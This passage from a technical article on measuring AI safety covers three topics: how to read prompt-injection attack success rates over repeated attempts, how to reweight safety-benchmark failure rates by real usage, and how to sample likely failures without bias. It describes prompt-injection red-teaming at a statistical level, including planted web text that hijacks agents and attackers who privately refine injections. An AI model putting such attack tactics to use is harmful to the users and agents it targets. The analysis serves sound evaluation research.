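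If every goal had a 4.7% chance of being achieved on each independent attempt, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The reported rates are lower, as the formula predicts when goals differ in difficulty. Attackers achieve the easy goals early, so later attempts are mostly on hard goals and succeed less often. Of the goals not achieved in the first ten attempts, only about 44% were achieved in the next ninety. Similar attempts would also lower the rates, because an attack that has failed once will probably fail again with small changes.

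The table compares the reported figures with three invented sets of goals.

| Chance of success at each attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% for every goal | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 7.5% for 63% of goals, zero for the rest | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 7.8% for 60% of goals, 0.08% for the rest | 4.7% | 33.7% | 63.1% | 82.0% |
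| Reported for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | no figure |

The second and third sets fit the reported figures almost equally well, but their predicted success rates for an attacker who makes a thousand attempts differ by 19 percentage points. In one set, more than a third of the goals can never be reached, while in the other, many of those goals only take longer. Three points on the curve are too few to show which set is closer to the truth, so we can't reliably extend the curve to more persistent attackers without testing them.

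The number of attempts also changes how far apart models appear. On the same chart, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had rates of 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0%. Its rate was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 after one attempt, but 1.5 times after a hundred. The comparison changes again if we count the goals that attackers still hadn't reached after a hundred attempts, which were 37% for Opus 4.5 and 8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

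Willison took the chart to mean that single attempts at prompt injection still work one time in twenty. That rate applies to the benchmark's attacks, which Gray Swan took from a contest where thousands of expert red-teamers refined their attacks, keeping a subset that had worked against several models. This is selection on failure again, and an average attack by an average attacker would presumably succeed less often, while Anthropic expects determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to succeed more often.

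### The same model under other protocols

VentureBeat mislabelled the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as coding results. The card reports a separate coding test, which uses Shade, an automated attacker also from Gray Swan that adapts its prompt injections as it goes. With extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.3% of cases after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. Without it, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. The mislabelling made the model look far more vulnerable to attack when coding than it was in the coding test.

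VentureBeat also listed Opus 4.5's 4.7% in a table of single-attempt attack success rates for coding, beside 89% for GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it and 5% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model. The 89% came from outside firms and the 5% from a test of requests for malicious code, so the row mixes different goals, attackers and success criteria. VentureBeat warns that such differences make direct comparison difficult, but a reader who looks only at the table would conclude that Opus 4.5 and o1 are about equally secure.

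A small test can produce odd results even within one card. Anthropic used Shade to attack models that operate a computer through its screen, with and without added safeguards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the safeguards cut the one-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate after 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The safeguards are unlikely to have helped the attacker. Every 200-attempt rate in this test is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios and that the rise came from a single one. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking scored 0% in the same test, even after 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks.

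The next model's results looked much worse. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks through a graphical interface, again with extended thinking, succeeded 17.8% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Opus 4.6 may have been easier to hijack on a screen than its predecessor, or Anthropic may have brought in the stronger attacks it had promised. Either could explain the change from 0% to 78.6%, and only running the same attacks against both models would show which did.

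Rates from later in 2026 are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Gray Swan's prompt injection test, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports. Claude models have very probably become harder to hijack, but the seventeenfold difference between Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten attempts and Opus 5's 2.0% has no clear meaning, because the two figures come from different Gray Swan benchmarks.

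Protocols can also rank models differently, so which model is more secure depends on which attacker matters to the reader. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but that its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two earlier models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same card that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection.

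### From a success rate to incidents in use

An attack success rate is a conditional figure: it gives the chance of success once someone with a certain goal and a certain skill makes a certain number of attempts. To forecast incidents, a developer also needs to know how many such people there are. Let N(g, c, k) be the number of attackers with goal g and skill c who make k attempts in a year, and let A(g, c, k) be their chance of succeeding at least once. The expected number of successful attackers is then

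Σ N(g, c, k) × A(g, c, k).

Suppose 1,000 people attack Opus 4.5, with goals and skill like those in Gray Swan's benchmark. If 900 of them try once, 90 try ten times and 10 try a hundred times, about 79 will succeed. If 10 try once, 90 try ten times and 900 try a hundred times, about 598 will succeed. The model and its published rates are the same in both cases. With ten times as many attackers, both totals would be ten times as large.

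Prompt injection adds another unknown. Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public web page could compromise any AI agent that reads it. The number of incidents depends on how many agents visit the page and on that text's success rate, which may be far from the benchmark average. An attacker who tests many texts in private and publishes only the one that works would attack each victim only once, yet succeed much more often than a one-attempt rate suggests.

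Gray Swan's benchmark measures A for its own goals and attacks, but not N. The prompt injection section of the Opus 4.5 card also has no count of real attackers, and no data on their goals, persistence or skill.

Contests come closer to measuring attackers' persistence and skill. VentureBeat describes one, run by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, with 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and success rates between 1.47% and 6.49%. But contestants may differ greatly from criminals in both persistence and skill. Developers are in a better position to count attempts at misuse, at least those by their own customers. Anthropic says it monitors for malicious coding activity and acts against accounts, so it presumably has a count of the attempts it detects, but not of those it misses.

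### What the metric can do

None of this matters to a tester who is looking for a weakness to repair. A single attack that works reliably proves that the weakness exists, whatever the distribution of goals, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents the company's automated red-teamer as a way to find and fix vulnerabilities before wider deployment. For this purpose, a success rate helps engineers tell whether an attack gets around the safeguards rarely or reliably.

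A rate is also informative when the protocol stays fixed and only the model or its safeguards change. Anthropic tested two versions of its Claude browser extension this way, giving an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The Shade coding test likewise used the same kind of attacker against Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With extended thinking, the rate after 200 attempts was 70.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10.0% for Opus 4.5, which is good evidence that Opus 4.5 resists this attacker better.

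Keeping the protocol fixed becomes harder as models improve. OpenAI reports that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A developer who switches to a stronger attacker can't compare the new results with earlier ones without also running that attacker against the old models.

Success rates over many attempts can also give a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers had a better than even chance of success against Gemini 3 Pro within ten attempts, while Opus 4.5 required between ten and a hundred attempts for an even chance. It is safer to report the number of attempts needed to achieve half the goals, along with the share not achieved by the end of testing, than to report an average. Dividing 1 by the one-attempt rate gives an average of about 21 attempts for Opus 4.5, but this assumes that all goals are equally difficult,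 and there is no finite average if some goals can never be achieved. If each attempt takes time or risks detection, a defence that raises the number of attempts needed may deter people, even though it won't stop those willing to keep trying.

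## Reweighting suite results by how often each kind of request occurs

To forecast failures in ordinary use, a developer needs to know how often users make each kind of request. A tester can then average the suite's results, weighting each kind of request by its frequency in use. This method, called *reweighting*, corrects part of the selection effect after the tests are over and requires no new prompts.

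### Weights for categories and weights for prompts

The simpler form of reweighting is *post-stratification*. The tester sorts the suite's prompts into categories and measures the failure rate f_c in each category c. Multiplying each rate by P(c), the category's share of real use, and adding up the products gives

estimated failure rate in use = Σ P(c) f_c.

Pollsters also reweight their results when too few young people answer a survey. In the earlier worked example, post-stratification changes the evenly split suite's failure rate from about 5% to 0.11%, the true rate in use.

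*Importance weighting* gives each prompt its own weight, an estimate of the ratio w(x). If y_i is 1 when the model fails on prompt i and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is

Σ w(x_i) y_i / Σ w(x_i).

If every prompt in a category has the same weight, P(c)/Q(c), the two methods give the same answer. Individual weights can also correct for differences inside a category, such as too many long prompts, but they are much harder to obtain because few suite prompts occur word for word in a chat log, so testers can't just count them. A common solution is to train a classifier on equal numbers of suite prompts and real ones. If the classifier rates a prompt as four times as likely to be real as to come from the suite, the prompt's weight is 4. The result becomes unreliable when the classifier can tell the two collections apart almost perfectly, because nearly all the suite prompts then get weights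 close to zero and a handful determine the result. AdvBench and HarmBench might well have this problem, given how different Kaur found them from everyday queries.

Both methods assume that the suite covers every category of real request, since reweighting can't supply results for a category that was never tested. They also assume that p(x) is the same in the test as in use. Post-stratification further assumes that the model fails as often on a category's suite prompts as on real requests in that category.

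### AIR-Bench failure rates and WildChat frequencies

Yu and colleagues illustrate post-stratification with *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a publicly available safety benchmark. It has 5,694 prompts covering 314 risk categories, or about 18 per category, drawn from government regulations and company policies. For each of 20 models, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of prompts in each category that the model did not refuse by the share of WildChat conversations in that category. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results demonstrate the method but don't apply to current products. The table shows the calculation for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

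| Category | Failure rate on AIR-Bench | Share of use in WildChat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1.15% |
| Violence or extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| All four | 10.4% (average) | 6.91% (sum) | 1.28% (sum) |

These values come from the paper's appendix. A summary table in the main text lists the refusal rate and product for sexual content under violence, and vice versa.

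The model fails at similar rates on sexual content and violence, but the weighted figure for sexual content is almost ten times as high because WildChat users produce so much more of it. Sexual content accounts for nine tenths of the total. Yu and colleagues make this comparison their main point, since a developer who saw only the refusal rates might give both problems equal priority.

The unweighted failure rate of 10.4% and the weighted rate of 1.28% have different denominators. The first is an average over prompts in the four categories, while the second is a share of all use, including the 93% that falls outside them. Within the four categories, weighting by use raises the failure rate from 10.4% to 18.5% (1.28/6.91), because users most often make the kind of risky request the model handles worst. The drop to 1.28% comes entirely from counting the other 93% of use as free of failures.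 That is reasonable if "failure" means complying with a risky request in one of these four categories, but not if it means any unsafe response.

Yu and colleagues' method preserves the ranking of models within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. It can change the ranking on the total, although they state that it preserves rankings. On a simple average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus failed less often than Meta's Llama 3 8B (14.9% against 17.1%). When the categories were weighted by their frequency in WildChat, Opus failed more often (2.0% against 1.4%), because it refused fewer of the sexual prompts. A developer choosing between them would need to know which mix of requests to expect.

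The weighted total also counts every failure equally. Yu and colleagues point out that twice as many failures on extremism could do far more than twice the harm. A developer who ranked problems by the last column alone would put self-harm at the bottom.

### What the WildChat shares measure

The shares come from *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection. They measure how often OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic filter for harmful text, flagged content in each category. These flags don't reliably identify requests for forbidden help, because the filter might flag a passage from a romance novel that a user wants proofread and miss a politely worded request for help intimidating a neighbour. Zeng and colleagues designed AIR-Bench's prompts to make the risky intention clear to a human reader. The 19.4% and the 5.93% therefore describe different sets of messages, and their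 product estimates failures in use only if the model mishandles flagged messages as often as it mishandles AIR-Bench's prompts.

The filter also makes mistakes. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) tested OpenAI's tool on labelled prompts from real users. When the tool flagged a prompt, it was right 84.3% of the time, but it caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts. The usual correction multiplies the flagged share by the first figure and divides by the second, which makes the share about seven times as large. Applied to WildChat, this correction would put sexual content at 43% of all use. That is hard to believe, so the tool presumably catches sexual content in WildChat much more reliably than it caught toxic prompts in ToxicChat. A tester would have to measure the filter's errors separately for each category, on the same traffic that supplies the weights. *WildChat* also reports results from a second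 filter, Detoxify, which gave different figures and showed little agreement with OpenAI's tool.

The choice of chat log adds even more uncertainty, because the shares describe only the people whose conversations were logged. People used WildChat's chatbot for free on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, in exchange for letting researchers keep their conversations. The WildChat paper discusses how this may have drawn in more toxic use than other services see. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share. If the shares of the four categories shrank in proportion to these rates, Haiku's 1.28% would become about 0.65% with LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.03% with ShareGPT. The choice of log would then change the figure more than the weighting itself, which changed it by a factor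 of eight.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and present the calculation to show that even rough frequencies can change how people read a benchmark. The comparison between sexual content and violence holds up fairly well. With violence unchanged, the share of sexual content would have to fall from 5.93% to about 0.6% for the two products to be equal. In *sharetrawl*, an individual's collection of chats from several AI services, flags for sexual content still outnumber those for violence by almost four to one. But flags for misinformation are more than six times as common as those for sexual content, and flags for deception are more than three times as common. The calculation's four categories include neither, so a developer that relied on the 1.28% could overlook the risky requests its own users make most often.

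### Harder prompts inside each category

Even with perfect category shares, post-stratification corrects only the mix of categories. If the prompts inside a category are harder or more explicit than real requests, the weighted estimate is still too high. The covariance identity shows what remains. Applied within each category, it gives

failure rate in use = Σ P(c) [f_c + Cov_c(w, p)],

where Cov_c is the covariance over the suite's prompts in category c, with w rescaled to average 1 there. Post-stratification uses f_c and leaves out the covariance. This is harmless only if the prompts that are over-represented within a category are no more likely to cause failure than the rest.

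That seems unlikely for AIR-Bench. Language models drafted its prompts, and people edited them. Zeng and colleagues then added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appeal to an authority, such as "numerous cybersecurity experts", to make the prompts more effective against models with safety training. The grading is also strict. A reply that avoids the question without clearly refusing gets half a point, but the refusal rate includes only replies with full points, so evasive replies count as failures.

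If Haiku fails on 19.4% of AIR-Bench's sexual prompts but on only 2% of the messages that WildChat's filter flagged as sexual, the contribution of sexual content falls from 1.15% to 0.12%, and the total failure rate falls from 1.28% to 0.25%. The weighted estimate would then be about five times too high, even with every category share correct. The estimate can also be too low, because AIR-Bench tests only single messages and misses failures that emerge over longer conversations.

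Testers can reduce the problem by splitting categories more finely, for example by separating requests for fiction from requests for images of real people. But each split leaves fewer prompts per category and adds another frequency to measure. A better check is to draw a few hundred real messages from the most important category, grade the model's responses, and compare the failure rate with the suite's. For Haiku, that category would be sexual content, which accounts for nine tenths of the total.

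### The cost in precision

Reweighting also makes an estimate less precise, because a few prompts can end up with most of the weight. If each result has variance σ² and the results are independent, their weighted average has variance σ² Σw²/(Σw)². A simple average of n results has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted tests that would be as precise:

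n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

With equal weights, n_eff is the number of prompts in the suite. With unequal weights it is always smaller.

In a suite of 1,000 prompts, 900 might stand for kinds of request that together make up 1% of use, and the other 100 for the remaining 99%. Each of the 900 then has a weight of 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, and each of the 100 has a weight of 0.99/0.1, or 9.9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 9,801, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/9,801, or about 102, and the 900 prompts add almost nothing to the precision.

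Suppose 100 of a suite's 1,000 prompts represent 99% of real use and the other 900 represent the remaining 1%. After reweighting, one failure among the 100 common prompts raises the estimated failure rate by 0.99 percentage points, while one among the other 900 raises it by about 0.001. A single grading mistake on a common prompt can therefore outweigh hundreds of real failures on the others. A result with no failures is also much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests drawn from real use with no failures would put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. The reweighted suite is equivalent to only about 102 such tests, so its limit is roughly 3/102, or 2.9%.

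The formula assumes that all results are equally uncertain, so it understates the estimate's precision when most failures come from the over-represented prompts. The formula gives an effective sample size of about 510 for a suite of 1,000 prompts split evenly between ordinary and sensitive. But because the model fails on 10% of sensitive prompts and almost no ordinary ones, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 5,100 random draws from real use. Testers can exploit this by sampling more of the inputs the model is likely to fail on, provided they know each input's chance of selection.

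### Adding cheap grades to a weighted estimate

Reliable grading by experts is expensive, so a developer may have expert grades for only some of the prompts. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, developed estimators that combine such grades with cheap information about every prompt, such as scores from a language model acting as judge. One of them estimates a score weighted by deployment. In the notation used here, with Y for the expert's verdict and S for the judge's score, it is

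Ȳ_graded − β (S̄_graded − S̄_all).

Each bar marks an average weighted by w, taken either over the randomly chosen prompts that experts graded or over the whole suite. Suppose experts find a weighted failure rate of 6% on the graded prompts, while the judge's grades give 8% on the same prompts and 5% on the whole suite. The graded prompts probably happened to include more failures than the suite as a whole, so the estimate should be lower than 6%. With β = 0.5, it is 6 − 0.5 × (8 − 5), or 4.5%.

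The judge need not be accurate. Because experts grade a random subset, the two judge averages differ only by chance in a large sample, and a judge that is always too harsh inflates both. A poor choice of β makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Zhang and colleagues compute β from the data to minimize the variance. The variance is then 1 − (1 − π)R² times what it would be with the expert grades alone, where π is the share of prompts that experts graded and R² measures how well the judge's scores predict the weighted expert grades. If experts grade 10% of the prompts and R² is 0.8, the factor is 0.28, equivalent to having 3.6 times as many expert grades.

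These gains do not restore the precision lost to unequal weights. If experts grade every prompt, the correction disappears, leaving the plain weighted average, so the suite of 1,000 prompts still has an effective sample size of about 102.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test the deployment-weighted estimator, which they describe as a theoretical extension. They tested a related estimator that measures a model's accuracy separately at each level of some feature, such as the difficulty of a maths problem or the length of a question. They used 500 items from each of eight ability benchmarks, three models, and expert-quality labels for 50, 100 or 200 items at a time. The mean squared error was on average 5.5 times smaller than with the labelled items alone, compared with 2.6 times smaller for the best competing method. This is good evidence that judge scores can reduce the number of expert-quality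 labels needed on such benchmarks. The experiments don't show how well the weighted version would work for safety failures, which are rarer and which a judge may find harder to recognise.

The proof for the weighted version also requires that the weights are known and that the model performs equally well on a given kind of prompt in the suite and in use. Whether the weights are known depends on the available usage data. The second condition would fail if the suite's prompts within a category were harder than those in real use.

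### Where usage frequencies come from

Public chat logs contain the messages, so a tester can sort them into the suite's categories, or replay them with a new model and not need weights. But the logs age quickly and include traffic that isn't conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used WildChat-4.8M, an enlarged version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. Removing 3,099 network addresses eliminated 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the collection. Huge spikes in activity remained in the later months, so the analysis uses only conversations from before September 2024. Weights based on those conversations describe what people asked more than two years ago.

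AI companies have newer and much larger records but publish only summaries. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes OpenAI's best-known usage study, which classified 1.58 million messages sent from May 2024 to July 2025 by logged-in adults with consumer accounts. OpenAI now also publishes the topics of ChatGPT messages on a regularly updated page called Signals, with breakdowns by age and by typically masculine or feminine first names, and figures up to September 2026. The consumer data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) exclude business and education accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. A developer who sells mainly to businesses would get little help from these figures.

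Anthropic (2026) covers more kinds of product in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. This edition includes chat, the Cowork and Claude Code agents, and requests that other companies' software sends directly to Anthropic, but excludes requests sent to Claude through other providers. In chat and Cowork, 17% of conversations produced explanations, 15% produced documents and reports, and 11% produced guidance.

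Several of these figures change fast enough to make a set of weights outdated. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work-related messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025 in a sample of 100,000 consumer conversations. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* identifies multimedia as the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. A text-only suite misses much of that growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude's chat service fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months.

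Use also varies by day of the week and time of year. Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. For its March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a single week in February. Weights based on that week would miss the tax season almost entirely, so a model with a serious weakness in tax advice would look safer than it was in April.

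Testers also have to check which unit the usage shares are based on. OpenAI reports shares of messages, while Anthropic mostly reports shares of conversations. In Anthropic's data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Counting messages would therefore give the chat and Cowork conversations far more weight than counting conversations would. If testers measure failures per response, they should use shares of responses as weights.

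Safety testers have trouble using these summaries mainly because they sort use by topic, purpose or output. Someone with failure rates for fraud and hate speech can't weight them by the share of requests for recipes and reports. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated what copyright failures might cost a chatbot provider, because they needed to know how many messages are jailbreaks aimed at copyrighted text. About 1% of messages in WildChat contained well-known jailbreak prompts, but they had no reliable figure for how many of those concerned copyright. They used the full 1% and noted that this probably overstates the risk from jailbreaks, while leaving out people who simply ask for a paywalled article.

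### Weights from surveys and from assumptions

When no log has the right categories, testers sometimes use frequencies from outside AI. Yu and colleagues built a small suite of mental-health scenarios for US teenagers and weighted it with results from a national health survey, in which teenagers report experiences such as suicide attempts. They combined the survey results with an estimate that 5.4 million US teenagers have asked AI for mental-health advice, an assumed number of conversations per month, and each company's share of users. The weights come from a relevant population, but the survey counts teenagers rather than conversations, and a teenager in crisis may return to a chatbot every night or never mention the crisis to it.

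Weighted figures are also easy to misinterpret. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time, but the calculation assigns 59% of users to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude, a ratio of nearly 20 to 1. Because the burden differs by less than that, GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better per conversation once severity is taken into account. The figure of 14 is useful to a health agency deciding which company to contact first, but it would mislead a parent choosing a chatbot.

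Other weights are assumptions. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, combined scores on four reasoning benchmarks using weights they chose themselves and describe as "not uniquely correct". They also checked how their results change under other weights. A simple average is also an assumption, though readers may not notice it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of BIG-bench, which averages 204 deliberately varied tasks as if people needed each equally often. The paper recommends that benchmark publishers keep the usual average but add deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings.

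Reweighting would be easy for safety suites that report failure rates by category. If 90% of the risky requests to a counselling service concerned self-harm and 10% violence, Claude 3 Haiku's AIR-Bench results would imply a failure rate of 3.5% on those requests. For a storytelling app with 90% sexual content and 10% violence, they would imply 19.0%. Publishing the category rates lets each developer weight them by its own mix of requests. Even a developer with no usage data knows that the weighted rate must lie between the lowest and highest category rates, here 2.2% and 19.4%. Those limits depend on the suite's prompts being as difficult as the requests the service will receive.

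## Sampling likely failures on purpose without biasing the estimate

Testers who reweight an existing suite have to estimate the weights afterwards. A developer with production logs can set the weights in advance by choosing each logged conversation's chance of entering the graded sample. The sample can then contain a far larger share of failures than real use does and still give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in real use.

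### Dividing by the chance of selection

Suppose a log contains N conversations, and let y_i be 1 if the model failed in conversation i and 0 if it didn't. The tester gives every conversation a chance of selection, called its *inclusion probability* π_i, makes a random draw with those chances, and grades the conversations that come up. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which dates from 1952, is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ y_i / π_i,

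where the sum covers only the graded conversations. Conversation i adds y_i/π_i to the sum with probability π_i and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is π_i × y_i/π_i = y_i. The whole sum therefore averages out to the number of failures in the log. This holds for any inclusion probabilities as long as none of them is zero, so the tester can base them on a rough guess about where the failures are. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

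The correction doesn't work for a red-team suite because nobody knows the inclusion probabilities. Attackers write the prompts they think of and keep the ones that cause failures. Most ordinary user messages presumably had no chance of being included.

Conversations that users complain about have the same problem. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that complaints, flags and reviewers' attention often determine which conversations reach a human grader, so the graded conversations are usually not a probability sample. In the paper's example using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every response, the bias persisted as the number of graded responses grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

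Grading only the conversations with the highest risk scores fails too, because all the others have an inclusion probability of 0 and the sample contains no information about them. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a better way to use machine judgements. Three language models voted on whether each text in a set of administrative texts concerned research, and the voting patterns divided the texts into six groups. Human readers then labelled a random sample from every group, including texts that all three models had rejected.

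### A million conversations and an imperfect detector

Suppose a log contains 1,000,000 conversations, and a fast detector flags 10,000 of them as possible failures. Testers grade 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations and 500 randomly chosen unflagged ones. They find 100 failures among the flagged conversations and none among the unflagged.

| Group | Conversations | Graded | Inclusion probability | Weight of one failure | Failures found | Estimated failures |
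|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 500 | 0.0005 | 1,980 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 2,000 failures in 1,000,000 conversations, or 0.2%. The raw failure rate in the sample is 10%, which is 50 times too high because it ignores the inclusion probabilities.

Chance variation among the flagged conversations makes the 0.2% estimate uncertain by only about 0.035 percentage points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from failures the detector may have missed. The sample of 500 unflagged conversations contained no failures, but by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of all unflagged conversations could still be failures. That would be about 5,900 conversations, enough to raise the failure rate in use to about 0.8%. A single failure in the sample would have counted as 1,980 and nearly doubled the estimate.

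If the true rate were 0.2%, a plain random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about two failures. With exactly two, the sample's 95% upper limit would be about 0.63%, and the detector hasn't lowered it. The detector has raised the lower limit from about 0.04% to 0.17% and given the developer 100 failures to study instead of two.

Testers who mainly want a precise rate should grade fewer flagged conversations. Under a standard rule called *Neyman allocation*, the number graded in each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate of p. For the flagged group, this product is 10,000 × 0.4, or 4,000. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations is a failure, the product for that group is about 31,300, so 887 of the 1,000 conversations the testers grade should be unflagged. They would find only about 23 failures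 among the flagged conversations. An even split is the most precise choice only if the detector has missed about 16 failures in the whole log.

A detector can also stop working without anyone noticing. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, used an automatic checker to decide when people should label the output of a network that reads handwritten digits. People would label a sample only if the checker's estimate of accuracy fell below 80% or dropped more than five points below the figure from before release. After three rounds, the researchers swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the incoming data. Accuracy fell from 86% to 70%, but the checker's estimate stayed around 87% and never triggered labelling. The checker relied on the training data and the network, neither of which reflected the change. Another checker, which also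 had rules about which digits each input form could contain, detected the drop at once. Testers who always grade some unflagged conversations, whatever the detector reports, have a chance of catching such a change.

### The method's origin in image classification

Software researchers developed much of this approach for neural networks that classify images, where labelling is expensive and good classifiers make few errors. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduced DeepEST, a method for finding many errors while estimating how common they are.

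DeepEST draws images one at a time from a large unlabelled pool, starting with one chosen uniformly at random. Each later image comes from a weighted draw with probability 0.8 and from a uniform draw with probability 0.2. The weighted draw favours images that seem likely to be misclassified, because the classifier's confidence is low or the image is unlike the training data. The weights also depend on which images are already in the sample, so the search can keep drawing from a cluster of likely errors.

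At each step the program records q, the probability with which it chose the new image. A person labels the image, and the program divides the result (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) by q to estimate the number of errors among the images that were still in the pool. It then adds the errors found earlier and divides by the pool's original size to estimate the error rate. DeepEST averages these error rates over all the steps.

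Guerriero and colleagues tested the method on five classifiers, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes). Each pool had 10,000 images, and each test used 200 labels and ran 30 times. The table compares uniform random sampling with two versions of DeepEST, one that uses only the classifier's confidence and one that combines confidence with distance from the training data. An error ratio above 1 means the estimate is less precise than one from uniform sampling.

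| Classifier | True error rate | Errors found, uniform | Errors found, confidence | Errors found, combined | Squared-error ratio, confidence | Squared-error ratio, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 0.95% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 1.3% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
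| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The confidence version found the most errors in every case, up to 23 times as many as uniform sampling, but its estimates were always less precise. The combined version found fewer errors but gave much better estimates for the two most accurate classifiers. The ratios are rough because there were only 30 repetitions, but they show that finding errors and measuring their frequency partly conflict.

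The estimate is less precise when the classifier makes an error on an image that looked safe. If the weighted draw would almost never pick that image, its chance of selection is about a fifth of what it would be under uniform sampling, so the error counts about five times as much. In a sample of 200, one such error adds about 2.5 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than the true error rate of either MNIST classifier.

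*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a larger experiment by the same team, compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles for self-driving cars, with pools of up to 60,500 images. Besides uniform sampling and DeepEST, the methods included a proportional draw, which selects images with probability proportional to their risk scores, and stratified sampling, which sorts images into ten groups by risk score and samples uniformly within each group. On MNIST, with low confidence as the risk score, labeling 200 images revealed an average of 14.6 errors with uniform sampling, 38.4 with stratified sampling, 69.8 with the proportional draw and 80.5 with DeepEST.

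DeepEST's estimates were significantly worse than those of most other methods. Guerriero and colleagues ranked the methods in 24 combinations of circumstances, such as sample size and type of risk score. For precision, stratified sampling ranked in the top three in 22 combinations, uniform sampling in 12, and DeepEST in none. The proportional draw was the most consistent compromise between precision and the number of errors found, placing in the top three 23 times.

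One of the new methods picked a group in proportion to its risk, then picked an image from that group. Its estimate was occasionally far off, which happened when it drew an image that the classifier had got wrong with high confidence. A tester who uses a language model's own confidence as a risk score should expect the same problem, because a confident wrong answer would have a small probability of being sampled and therefore a very large weight.

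### Applications to language models

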